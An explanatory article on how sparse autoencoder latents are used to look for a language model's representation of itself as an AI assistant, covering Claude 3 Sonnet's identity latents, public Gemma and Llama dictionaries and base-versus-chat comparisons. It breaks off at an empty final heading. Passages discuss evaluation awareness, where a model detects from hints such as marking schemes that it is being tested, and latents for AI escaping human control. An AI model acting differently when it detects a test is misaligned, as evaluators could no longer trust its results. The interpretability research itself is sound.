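# Sparse dictionary features for a language model's own identity as an AI assistant

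## Dictionaries, chat models and what a "self" latent could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemma are language models with further training, and when asked "Who are you?" they usually answer that they are an AI and name their maker. Researchers look for the internal states behind such answers with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that split a model's internal activity into a long list of directions. Many of these directions respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as text about robots and chatbots, the assistant's side of a conversation, or signs that the conversation is a test. Whether any of these directions is the model's representation of itself depends on what the direction tracks and how the model uses it.

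### Activations and dictionaries

While a model processes a text, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a running sum, called the residual stream, of the token's starting values and the outputs of the layers so far. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its own output to it. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, and the layers with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

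The meaning, on the usual working assumption, sits in directions through that space. A model can also pack in more directions than it has numbers, provided they are nearly perpendicular and only a few are in use at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching for them. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), whose *Gemma Scope 2* is a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, it consists of two equations:

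$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths, and the function σ sets negative or weak ones to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to rebuild x. A direction and its strength form a latent, and the full set of latents is a dictionary. Many papers say "feature" instead of "latent". McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the autoencoder learned from the concepts the model supposedly uses, which is a useful caution when the concept is "self".

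Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 1), and the dictionary has three latents. The first has direction (1, 0) and fires on text about robots, the second has direction (0, 1) and fires on dialogue, and the third has direction (−0.6, −0.8) and fires on recipes. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and subtracts 0.5, which gives 2.5 for robots, 0.5 for dialogue and −3.1 for recipes. σ turns the −3.1 into 0. With no decoder bias, the rebuilt activation is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The token is therefore represented as mostly robots, with a little dialogue and no recipes, and the reconstruction leaves out a remainder of (0.5, 0.5).

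Training balances that remainder against sparsity by adding a penalty to the squared error, which is 0.5 here. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, penalised the total strength of the latents, which is 3 in the example, while McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active latents, which is 2. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and they rebuilt at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Failing to find a latent for something is therefore rather weak evidence that the model lacks it.

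Latents don't come with names from training, so people name them by looking at the texts on which they fire most strongly. Since nobody can do this for millions of latents, another language model usually writes the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. The labelling model is shown texts on which the latent has high and low values and asked what the high-value texts have in common. A model then marks whether further texts contain the proposed concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks agree with the latent's values.

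*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT5-mini to label 36,864 latents of the small model SmolLM2, based on the sixteen contexts that activated each latent most strongly. Some labels are precise, such as the one for keyboard keys and shortcuts. Another, described as short, identifier-like tokens, covers file extensions, the M of "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A label such as "AI becoming self-aware" comes from the same kind of process, so it deserves the same suspicion.

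Templeton and colleagues tested two possible labels for a latent, "typo" and "error in code", using prompts where only one of them applied. The latent had fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program and on the same bug in two other programming languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it did fire on a division by zero. These results ruled out "typo" and fit "error in code". The same approach works for identity latents.

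Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in which a classifier using Gemma latents did no better than one using the raw activations. They attribute this partly to an SAE's reconstruction of an activation holding less information than the original. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to specify, and less useful for acting on a concept already chosen. If that is right, a dictionary is well suited to finding which concepts are active in a model when someone asks it who it is. A simpler method may do as well or better on a question fixed in advance, such as whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

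### Base models, chat models and template tokens

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model will continue a novel, a forum thread or a computer program. It can already imitate an assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript of a helpful one. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further on dialogues and reinforcing the replies they want.

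In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the language model from "the Assistant", the character it writes. On their account, the base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it suggests that much of what a "self" latent in a chat model responds to should already exist in the base model, as part of its representations of people, robots and fictional assistants. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models' latents. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary trained on both models at once.

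A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous string, with special template tokens marking where each turn starts and ends. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* illustrates the format for Gemma 3 and earlier with a knock-knock joke. The prompt begins with a start-of-turn marker, the word "user", a line break, the words "knock knock" and an end-of-turn marker. After another line break, it ends with a second start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and a line break. Only these last few tokens mark the next turn as the model's, and they make a reply from the model's side the most probable continuation. Gemma then generates "who is there" and an end-of-turn marker.

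The tokens differ between model families and generations. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new start and end markers and a system role for instructions, which the earlier format lacked. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet used the plain words "Human:" and "Assistant:".

The chat template makes identity latents harder to find because it accompanies every question. A latent that responds to the start of the model's turn will fire as strongly on a request for a soup recipe as on "Who are you?" Templeton and colleagues therefore ran a question about the weather in the same format and discarded the latents that also fired on it. This removes latents for what all chats have in common, but it may also remove a latent for the assistant persona if the persona is present whenever the model answers.

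### Four readings of a latent that fires on "Who are you?"

A latent that survives the filter could represent AI as a topic, because the question, when put to a chatbot, brings up artificial minds in general, as a newspaper article on robots would. It could represent the current speaker, which any model needs to track to continue a play or an interview. It could represent the assistant persona, meaning the particular character with its manner and self-description. Or it could represent the system's own present circumstances, meaning that this model is now answering in this conversation, which may be a test.

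The four readings make the same prediction for the single question but different predictions for some other prompts. The table gives each reading's predictions for four such prompts. For the last one, the researcher runs the same chat twice, the second time with a hint that it is a test, such as a marking scheme at the end of an attached file.

| If the latent represents | A page from a novel about a robot, without dialogue | A job interview between two people | A chat in which the model plays a doctor | The same chat with and without a hint of a test |
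|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a topic | Fires | Silent | Silent unless AI comes up | Same in both |
| The speaker whose turn it is | Silent | Fires, and shifts as the turn passes | Fires as in any chat | Same in both |
| The assistant persona | Silent | Silent | Weakens | Same in both |
| The system's present circumstances | Silent | Silent | Fires as in any chat | Differs |

These predictions are idealised, and every prompt complicates them, especially the role-play. If the model is writing the Assistant, and the Assistant is pretending to be a doctor, a persona latent could stay active during the role-play. A latent that turns off when the doctor appears is good evidence for the persona reading, but one that stays active doesn't settle the question.

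The hint also needs a control. A latent for the topic of examinations would activate on a marking scheme in any text, so the researcher should put the same words into a story about a schoolgirl sitting her finals. Only a latent that activates in the chat but not in the story is a candidate for representing the system's own circumstances. Even then, the researcher should try several wordings of the hint, because the latent may represent marking schemes instead.

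A dictionary's latents also may not match these distinctions. Templeton and colleagues warn that some results could change if fine-grained concepts about AI were grouped into latents differently. One latent may combine AI as a topic with the assistant persona, and a larger dictionary may split that latent.

### Self-models and situational awareness

A self-model is the information about itself that a system holds and uses, as distinct from what it knows about AI in general. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't act on this until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge, and a language model trained on many papers about language models could lack it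 too.

Berglund and colleagues build their definition of situational awareness on this. A model has it if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models of its type, if it can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, and if both pieces of knowledge are self-locating. They have in mind a human engineer's level of understanding for the first condition. In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best and failed the other two conditions.

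"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" tested only one ingredient of situational awareness. It trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question in English. The models failed when each description appeared in a single wording. With hundreds of paraphrases, they began to answer in German, and larger models did better. So a model can turn a fact stated in the third person into its own behavior, at least when the prompt tells it which character to be. Working out which character it is without being told would be a further step.

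Berglund and colleagues thought that a model could gain general knowledge from text prediction, and that a sufficiently detailed picture of the world might come to include which model it is and who made it. Chat training directly rewards accurate statements about the model itself, but they doubted that such a small share of the training could add much new knowledge. They left open how much each kind of training contributes.

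Later definitions require less. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as situationally aware if it knows its identity and facts about itself, can draw inferences about its situation, and acts on what it knows. For this definition, the survey cites Laine and colleagues, among others. In 2024 they built the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions in seven task categories. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) treats distinguishing between training, evaluation and deployment as one of three facets of situational awareness. A model's awareness that it is being tested has since become known as evaluation awareness.

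A chat model that reliably states its name and maker has a thin self-model, but it may be unable to detect whether the current conversation is a test. Benchmarks like that of Laine and colleagues also score answers, which a model might get right by reciting a sentence from its training. Examining the latents could in principle distinguish recitation from something more, which is the main reason to study them here.

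### What a latent has to do besides fire

Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem: when an internal state represents something rather than merely accompanying it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient. The state carries information about the thing, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings. Finally, the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. None of these conditions requires consciousness, and Yetman leaves open whether states that meet them amount to beliefs or knowledge.

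Carrying information is a matter of degree, and one can calculate it. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Take 200 chats, half of them tests, and a latent that fires in 90 of the tests and 10 of the others. Without the latent, an observer's uncertainty about whether a given chat is a test is 1 bit. Knowing whether the latent fired brings it down to about 0.47, so the latent carries about 0.53 bits. Had it fired in 50 of each, it would carry none. This is why a latent has to respond selectively: one that fires on every mention of AI, or on every turn of the assistant, says little about the system itself.

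Something can carry information without representing it, though. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the map only to find streets, so it represents the streets and not the ink. The corresponding test for a latent is steering, which means changing its strength while the model runs and watching the output. If suppressing an "assistant" latent doesn't change the answer to "Who are you?", the model probably isn't using the information that the latent carries about being an assistant. Any change in output also has to fit the latent's supposed content, because pushing hard enough on almost any direction will disturb a model somehow.

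A latent can be selective and causally effective and still have nothing to do with a self-model. Templeton and colleagues make this point about a latent for AI as a danger to humanity, which the model may use simply to explain that its training made it harmless. A self-model latent must also carry information that is true of this system in particular. A latent that fires equally for a talking computer in a short story and for the model writing the reply does not distinguish between them. Researchers can test for this by holding the topic constant and varying the facts, for example by giving Gemma a transcript of Claude describing itself and then asking Gemma about its own maker. A latent that belongs to Gemma's self-model should respond differently to the transcript and the question.

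*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists misrepresentation as a criterion for representation, alongside information and use: a state that represents something must also be able to represent it falsely. Suppose a user in ordinary deployment accidentally pastes in an old marking scheme. A latent thought to represent being tested fires, and the model begins to behave as it does in tests. If the latent does represent being tested, the model has mistaken its situation, and that mistake helps explain the behaviour. But if the latent only means that a marking scheme is present, it fired correctly, and the behaviour can't be explained by a mistake about the model's situation.

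## Which latents fire when a model is addressed as an assistant

To find latents for the model's idea of itself, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" Each prompt began with "Human:" and the question, and ended with "Assistant:". From a dictionary of about one million latents, the researchers collected those that fired most strongly across the four prompts and dropped any that also fired on "What is the weather today?" Their list has twelve latents. The questions don't mention computers, robots or AI, so any latents on those subjects must come from the chat format or from what the model has learned about the assistant.

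When searching for latents, the team usually measured them at the last token of a prompt. Here that would be the colon after "Assistant", where the model has read the question and is about to choose the first word of its reply. A latent active there may concern the question, the speaker or the coming answer. The table shortens the twelve labels and gives an ordinary reason why each latent might fire. Templeton and colleagues suggest the reasons for 1M/504281 and 1M/194792, and the others are guesses.

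| Latent | What the label describes | An ordinary reason for it to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | "I'm fine" and other insincere answers to "how are you?" | "How are you doing?" invites this answer |
| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls and angels | Writing about minds often mentions souls |
| 1M/1040281 | A robot or AI called "she" or "he" | The questions treat a machine as a person |
| 1M/566660 | Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings | The reply will call its speaker an AI |
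| 1M/504281 | An AI that becomes self-aware, escapes control and threatens humanity | The reply may explain that training made the model harmless |
| 1M/109078 | Being trapped or confined, as in a bottle | "In your head" places something inside a container |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency | The reply will deny having feelings |
| 1M/626060 | The speaker's own "I" and "me" | The reply will begin with "I" |
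| 1M/17167 | Quotation marks and reported speech | Such questions occur mostly in dialogue |
| 1M/468028 | Negation and absence | The reply will contain "don't" or "not" |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing service work | The reply will offer help |
| 1M/579238 | Characters who learn that they are fictional | The speaker has to comment on its own nature |

Templeton and colleagues tentatively conclude from this list that Claude's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. How well the list supports this conclusion depends partly on which latents it leaves out.

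### Latents for the chat itself

Several other latents fired on many kinds of prompts in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. Templeton and colleagues show the web texts that activate three of them most strongly.

The latent 1M/761524, labelled "Chat bots", fires on people talking to machines. In one excerpt someone asks Google who made it, and in another a bot gives its name as Olivia. Two more are scenes where a character asks Amazon's Alexa whether it loves them or is happy. 1M/546766, labelled "Dialogue", fires on almost any kind of conversation, including a chat between "Me" and "Him", a subtitle for a character called Ella, and a candidate's "I don't know" after about fifteen seconds of silence.

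The third, 1M/80091, is labeled "Dialogue speakers / assistants" and fires especially reliably on chats with Claude. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it plays an important part in representing the assistant persona, partly because the model answered "Who are you?" as a human when they clamped the latent to a negative value. None of its top five web texts mentions an AI. Four are lines of dialogue with named speakers ("Me" closing an interview, "NPC", "Host" and "Secretary"), and the fifth is a narrative passage in which an assistant stares at a book.

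These three latents aren't among the twelve, presumably because they also fire on the weather question. The list therefore omits the best candidate for the persona it is supposed to describe. It is better understood as a list of the latents that personal questions activate beyond those already active in an ordinary chat.

### A dictionary that had never seen a chat

Claude 3 Sonnet is a chat model, but Templeton and colleagues trained its dictionaries on activations from text that resembled parts of its pretraining data and contained no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. SAE training favors latents that help reconstruct the training activations, so it did not favor a latent for something that occurs only when Claude is answering a user.

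An SAE could lead a researcher to report that a model's persona is a mixture of concepts when the model represents it as a single direction. Suppose that direction is (0.6, 0.8) and has strength 5 in some chat, so the activation is (3, 4). If the dictionary has a latent for androids with direction (1, 0) and one for service work with direction (0, 1), the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly as 3 units of androids and 4 of service work.

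If the training text had contained many chats, the SAE could have learned a single latent for the direction (0.6, 0.8). One active latent with strength 5 incurs a smaller penalty than two with a total strength of 7, under either of the two usual sparsity penalties. Without chats in the training text, the extra latent would not reduce the penalty.

The mixture might still be the right description, because the model may build the persona from its concepts of androids and shop assistants and reuse those two directions whenever it answers a user. The activation would be (3, 4) whether the persona is made of these web concepts or is a new concept that overlaps with them, so the dictionary can't separate the two cases. Training a second dictionary on chats would help, as would comparing the chat model with its base model.

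The lack of chats in the example texts also affects the labels. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of mostly web text, and they warn that these texts may not clearly show what a chat-related latent does. If a latent fires mainly on Claude's own replies and occasionally on film subtitles, its label will describe film subtitles.

Still, latents learned from web text fire readily on chats, and the chatbot latent responds even to the bare format of a conversation with Claude. This suggests that the persona has something in common with the interviews, chatbots and voice assistants found on the web.

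### Tropes, denials and small talk

Claude's likely answer to "How do you feel?" is that it is an AI, doesn't have feelings as humans do, and is happy to help. A model about to write this needs the first person, a negation, the idea of an artificial being, the claim that machines lack emotions, and something of a service employee's manner. These account for five of the twelve latents. Templeton and colleagues raise the possibility that the model may use emotion latents to say that it has no emotions. They also warn that an active latent for consciousness doesn't show that the model is conscious, and that one for dangerous AI doesn't show that it has malicious goals.

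The case for the trope reading rests on the other latents, chiefly those for AI that escapes control, ghosts, entrapment, and characters who discover that they are fictional. A model doesn't obviously need any of these to deny having feelings. But many of the texts in which somebody asks a machine how it feels are stories, and the machine in them often turns out to be trapped, haunted or dangerous. A model trained to predict text would activate these associations when it meets the question, just as it might activate latents for fog and murder on reading "Baker Street". The trope reading therefore seems right in the weak sense that questions about the assistant's inner life activate directions the model also uses for fiction about machines.

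The list of twelve can't establish that the assistant persona identifies with these characters, because a latent for an AI that threatens humanity would fire whether the speaker identifies with that AI or is about to disown it. Templeton and colleagues mention a claim of this kind, that Claude's self-identity might include trace amounts of identification with violent fictional AIs, but only as an example of what future work might establish.

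The size of the dictionary also affects how specific the latents are. The label of 1M/504281 combines self-awareness, escape from human control and a threat to humanity. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found separate latents for a sentient AI that revolts (34M/12525953), a malicious self-aware AI (34M/5968758), an AI that causes unintended harm (34M/10247019) and the principle that AI must not harm humans (34M/6913409). If "How do you feel?" activated only the last of these, the result would look like an effect of safety training, whereas if it activated only the malicious AI latent, the result would look like a trope. In the smaller dictionary, both cases could produce the same entry in the list of active latents.

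The evidence for anthropomorphism is weaker, because the questions are themselves anthropomorphic. People ask each other "How are you doing?", and a latent for insincere replies to it would probably also fire in a conversation between two neighbours. The weather question doesn't control for this, because it differs from the other four in several ways. It isn't about the listener, feelings or a mind, and it isn't a greeting.

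A few more controls would separate these differences:

- "How do you feel?", put by one friend to another in a story, would identify latents for small talk and emotions.
- "What is it like to be a bat?", in the chat format, would identify latents for minds in general.
- "What is a language model?", in the chat format, would identify latents for AI as a topic.
- "Which company trained you?" asks about the assistant without asking about its feelings, so a self-model latent should survive it.

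The weather question also has the opposite fault. A chatbot without internet access may answer that, as an AI, it can't look up the forecast. If Claude 3 Sonnet was about to answer this way, latents for its own nature and limits were active on the control prompt, so the filter discarded them.

Even with a better filter, the latents would still be ranked by how strongly they fire, which is a poor guide to importance. On two unrelated prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly latents fired with how much removing each one changed the output, and found a correlation of only about 0.12. An estimate of each latent's influence on the output correlated much better with the effect of removal, at about 0.81. The published list therefore doesn't show whether the ghost-related latents affected Claude's answers at all.

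### What the labels conceal

Claude wrote most of the labels in the study's longer list of safety-relevant latents. One group, headed "Representations of Self", comes from the largest dictionary and includes latents for spirits and ghosts (34M/32218880), inanimate objects with desires or sentience (34M/20423309), inanimate objects without sentience (34M/15571126), code for prompting language models (34M/21254600) and the limitations of ChatGPT (34M/15323424). Going by the labels alone, these are topics a journalist or novelist might write about.

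Another latent in the group, 34M/19445844, has a label about AI systems that answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge premises and reject inappropriate requests. The label sounds like a description of the assistant persona, but it also closely matches the sentence OpenAI used to introduce ChatGPT in 2022, so the latent may just respond to that sentence and its many copies on the web.

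The headings can also mislead. Under "Situational awareness", the list includes latents for realising that a situation is different from what one had thought (1M/589858), watching someone without their knowledge (1M/858124) and suddenly feeling uneasy (1M/741533). None of these labels concerns a model's knowledge of its own training or deployment, which is what Berglund and colleagues mean by situational awareness.

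Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four latents more carefully, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They asked Claude 3 Opus to score about a thousand activations of each latent on how well the text fit the label. Strong activations fit very well, but weak ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They didn't run this test on the identity latents. Since the list of twelve doesn't include activation strengths, the ghost latent might have fired on Claude's chats as strongly as it does on a ghost story, or only weakly, as the bridge latent did on other landmarks.

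A label implies that the latent fires only when its concept is present (precision) and that it fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second condition harder to measure. A latent labelled "AI describing itself" could fire only on an assistant's self-descriptions and still miss most of them.

### Testing a latent labelled "AI assistant"

Templeton and colleagues label the latent 1M/80091 "Dialogue speakers / assistants" beside its web texts but "AI Assistant" in their steering experiment. These labels correspond to different interpretations of the latent, and a researcher could decide between them with the four prompts from the earlier table: the robot novel, the job interview, the doctor chat, and the same chat with and without a hint of a test.

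One of the web texts is the end of an interview, so the latent will probably fire on the job interview too. In an invented example, the researcher runs all the prompts and records the latent's highest value in each as a percentage of its maximum on web text. The latent reaches 58% in an ordinary chat, 3% in the robot novel, 60% in the job interview and 55% in the doctor chat. It reaches 57% in the chat both with and without the hint.

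The latent's value of 3 on the novel rules out the reading that it represents AI as a topic. Its value of 60 on the interview between two humans is strong evidence that it doesn't represent the assistant persona, since a persona latent should be inactive there, or the system's present circumstances. The unchanged value after the hint is further evidence against both readings. The remaining explanation is that the latent represents the current speaker. If the interview had given 4 and the doctor chat 15, the persona would have been the better explanation.

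The researcher should then check where in the interview the latent fires. If it reaches 60 at the start of every turn, for both the interviewer and the candidate, it marks that someone is beginning to speak but not who. A model that distinguishes the two speakers must use something else to do so.

The latent may also be responding to the word "assistant" itself. Claude 3 Sonnet's format marks the model's turn with this ordinary English noun, and one of the latent's top texts is a story that contains the noun but has no dialogue in the excerpt. To test this, the researcher can replace "Assistant:" with "Gardener:" and ask the same question. If the latent's value falls from 58 to 20, most of the response came from the word. Gemma has a similar problem because its marker contains the word "model", which on the web also refers to fashion models, model railways and statistical models.

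### The public dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders can't run these prompts through it, but they can use open models for which several groups have released dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 in *Gemma Scope* (2024), with over 30 million latents in total. Google announced a set for Gemma 3, by McDougall and colleagues, in December 2025. *Llama Scope* (2024) consists of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the interpretability company Goodfire released dictionaries for two Llama chat models.

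| Source | Model | Texts used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, chat | Text resembling parts of the pretraining data, without chats |
| Lieberum and colleagues, main set | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, base | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 1 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, chat set | Gemma 2 9B, chat | The same kind of documents, placed inside a user's turn |
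| McDougall and colleagues, main set | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 3 |
| McDougall and colleagues, chat set | Gemma 3, the same sizes, chat | Gemma's replies to prompts from two public collections |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B, base | SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots |

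These releases are mainly tools for other researchers. Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues report how well their dictionaries reconstruct activations, but they don't name any latents for AI systems, self-description or chat turns. The documented examples for Gemma come from other work, notably the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found with a crosscoder. Anyone searching the public sets for an identity latent has to start with automatic labels, and should know what kind of text the dictionary was trained on.

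Despite its name, the chat set for Gemma 2 was trained on ordinary pretraining documents. Lieberum and colleagues put the tokens that open a user's turn before each document and the tokens that open the model's turn after it. They trained on every position except the opening of the user's turn, where the activations are much larger and identical for every document. The training data therefore included the point at which the model is about to reply, but no replies. The SAE could learn a latent for that point, but it would have to learn any latent for the assistant's manner of answering from the documents themselves.

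The main set of dictionaries, trained on the base model, may serve nearly as well as the chat set for many purposes. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with both sets. Substituting the base dictionaries' reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than substituting those of the chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries compared less well on the share of variance left unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. If so, a base dictionary could do well on the average token and still lack the latents that matter for identity.

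For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, had each Gemma model answer them, and continued training the base dictionaries on the resulting conversations. Because each chat dictionary starts as a copy of a base dictionary, a researcher can find a latent for chatbots in the base version and see how the chat training changed it. A public demo of safety-relevant latents uses the 27B chat model.

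Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the company tried several combinations of data on Llama 3 8B and got the most effective latents for chat uses from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This supports the worry about Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. But that dataset contains conversations with 25 other chat models, many of which introduce themselves by name. If Goodfire used the replies unchanged, Llama was processing other assistants' self-descriptions, and a latent labelled "the assistant states its identity" may not be specific to Llama.

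Before release, Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the latents for the 8B model and 3.5 per cent for the 70B model because they were harmful or never fired. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. In these dictionaries, a missing latent is therefore even weaker evidence than in others that the model lacks a concept.

The labels for these sets may also fail to separate similar latents. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, labels latent 34001 of Goodfire's 70B set "release of versions and dates". Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generated that label. The page draws its examples from 10,000 LMSYS conversations of 128 tokens each, or roughly a hundred words, which often covers little more than the opening of a conversation. A latent for first replies, one for greetings and one for the assistant persona could look much the same in such examples,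 and a labelling model might give all of them the label "AI assistant responding to user".

### Latents that fire on much of the text

Most latents fire rarely, but some fire on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense latents are accidents of training, they deleted the directions the dense latents span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model.

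Some of these latents track position in the text. Sun and colleagues measured how the activation along each latent's direction changed with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, and found latents that tracked each of these distances. In a short chat, such a latent can easily be mistaken for one that represents the assistant, because the user's question comes first and the assistant's answer second. A latent that fires from the thirtieth token onwards will be inactive during a brief question and active throughout the reply. A latent that fires at the start of a paragraph will also fire at the start of the reply. Researchers can identify the first kind by putting a long preamble before the question, and inserting paragraph breaks into the user's message can help identify the second.

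Other dense latents seem to have meanings that depend on the surrounding text. Sun and colleagues describe two latents in layer 12, 7541 and 2009, that point in nearly opposite directions. In one document, 7541 fired on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, one fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

The researchers then steered Gemma towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. The second model rated the result unclear in about 4 per cent of cases when the passages came from the same document, and in about 71 per cent when they came from other documents. The pair appears to act as a kind of register for whichever topic is active, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard for humans to recognise.

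In a conversation about the model itself, one latent in such a pair might fire on text about the assistant's nature and the other on the user's requests. Someone who examined only conversations of that kind would label the first latent "AI describing itself", and steering within the same conversation might appear to confirm the label. A control question like the one about the weather does little to prevent this mistake. It removes latents that follow position, because the two prompts have the same form and nearly the same length, but it doesn't remove latents that follow the topic, because the topic changes too. The better test is to look at the latent in a dozen unrelated texts, since a latent that fires on casinos in one and healthcare in another isn't an identity latent.

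Removing all dense latents could make it harder to find a latent for the assistant persona. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent firing and found that an aggressive version could eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They also found that frequent latents tend to have slightly worse automatic labels, which is a reason to want fewer of them. But if the model's replies made up 70 per cent of the tokens in a collection of chats, a persona latent that stayed active throughout each reply would fire on 70 per cent of tokens. Applying the penalty while training the SAE on those chats would favour splitting this latent into narrower ones, perhaps for greetings, refusals and offers of help, and a researcher looking for a single assistant latent would find only these narrower ones.

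## Comparing a base model with its chat version: the method and the results in Claude

The latents that fire when a user asks Claude about itself could come from chat training, or the base model could already have learned them from web text. Researchers who have both versions of a model can investigate this by applying a dictionary trained on the base model to the chat model's activations, or by training a single dictionary on both models. The two methods differ in what they count as the same latent, which affects how much chat training seems to add.

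### Reading the chat model with the base model's dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues used the first method on Gemma 2 9B and found that the base dictionaries preserved the chat model's predictions nearly as well as the chat dictionaries did. The result is similar for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Replacing the chat version's middle-layer activations with zeros ruins its predictions on web text. Replacing them with reconstructions from either the base dictionary or one trained on the chat version avoids about 99 per cent of that damage. The base dictionary explains less of the variance in the activations, about 61 per cent compared with 69 per cent for the chat dictionary.

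Transfer fails on a few tokens with unusually large activations, mostly the marker at the start of a text and some line breaks. These make up less than 1 per cent of tokens, but the errors on them spread to the rest of the text. Transfer also fails for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights changed more than usual during chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that transfer depends on the model and on how its developers fine-tuned it.

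A dictionary may also reconstruct activations poorly because its training text lacked chats. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of the change of model, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. When the base models read chats instead of web text, their dictionaries left about 5 per cent more of the variance unexplained. Switching to the chat models' activations on chats added only another 2 to 3 per cent. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training. A base model trained this way has already been exposed to many examples of how assistants talk.

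*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes how a dictionary for a small Qwen chat model could not use a few latents to reconstruct the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. The dictionary was trained on the chat model's own activations, but on web text, and the remedy was to train a new one on chats.

Marks and colleagues count the transfer of dictionaries as evidence for their persona account. They add that reused directions may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly find those that are reused.

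### One dictionary for two models

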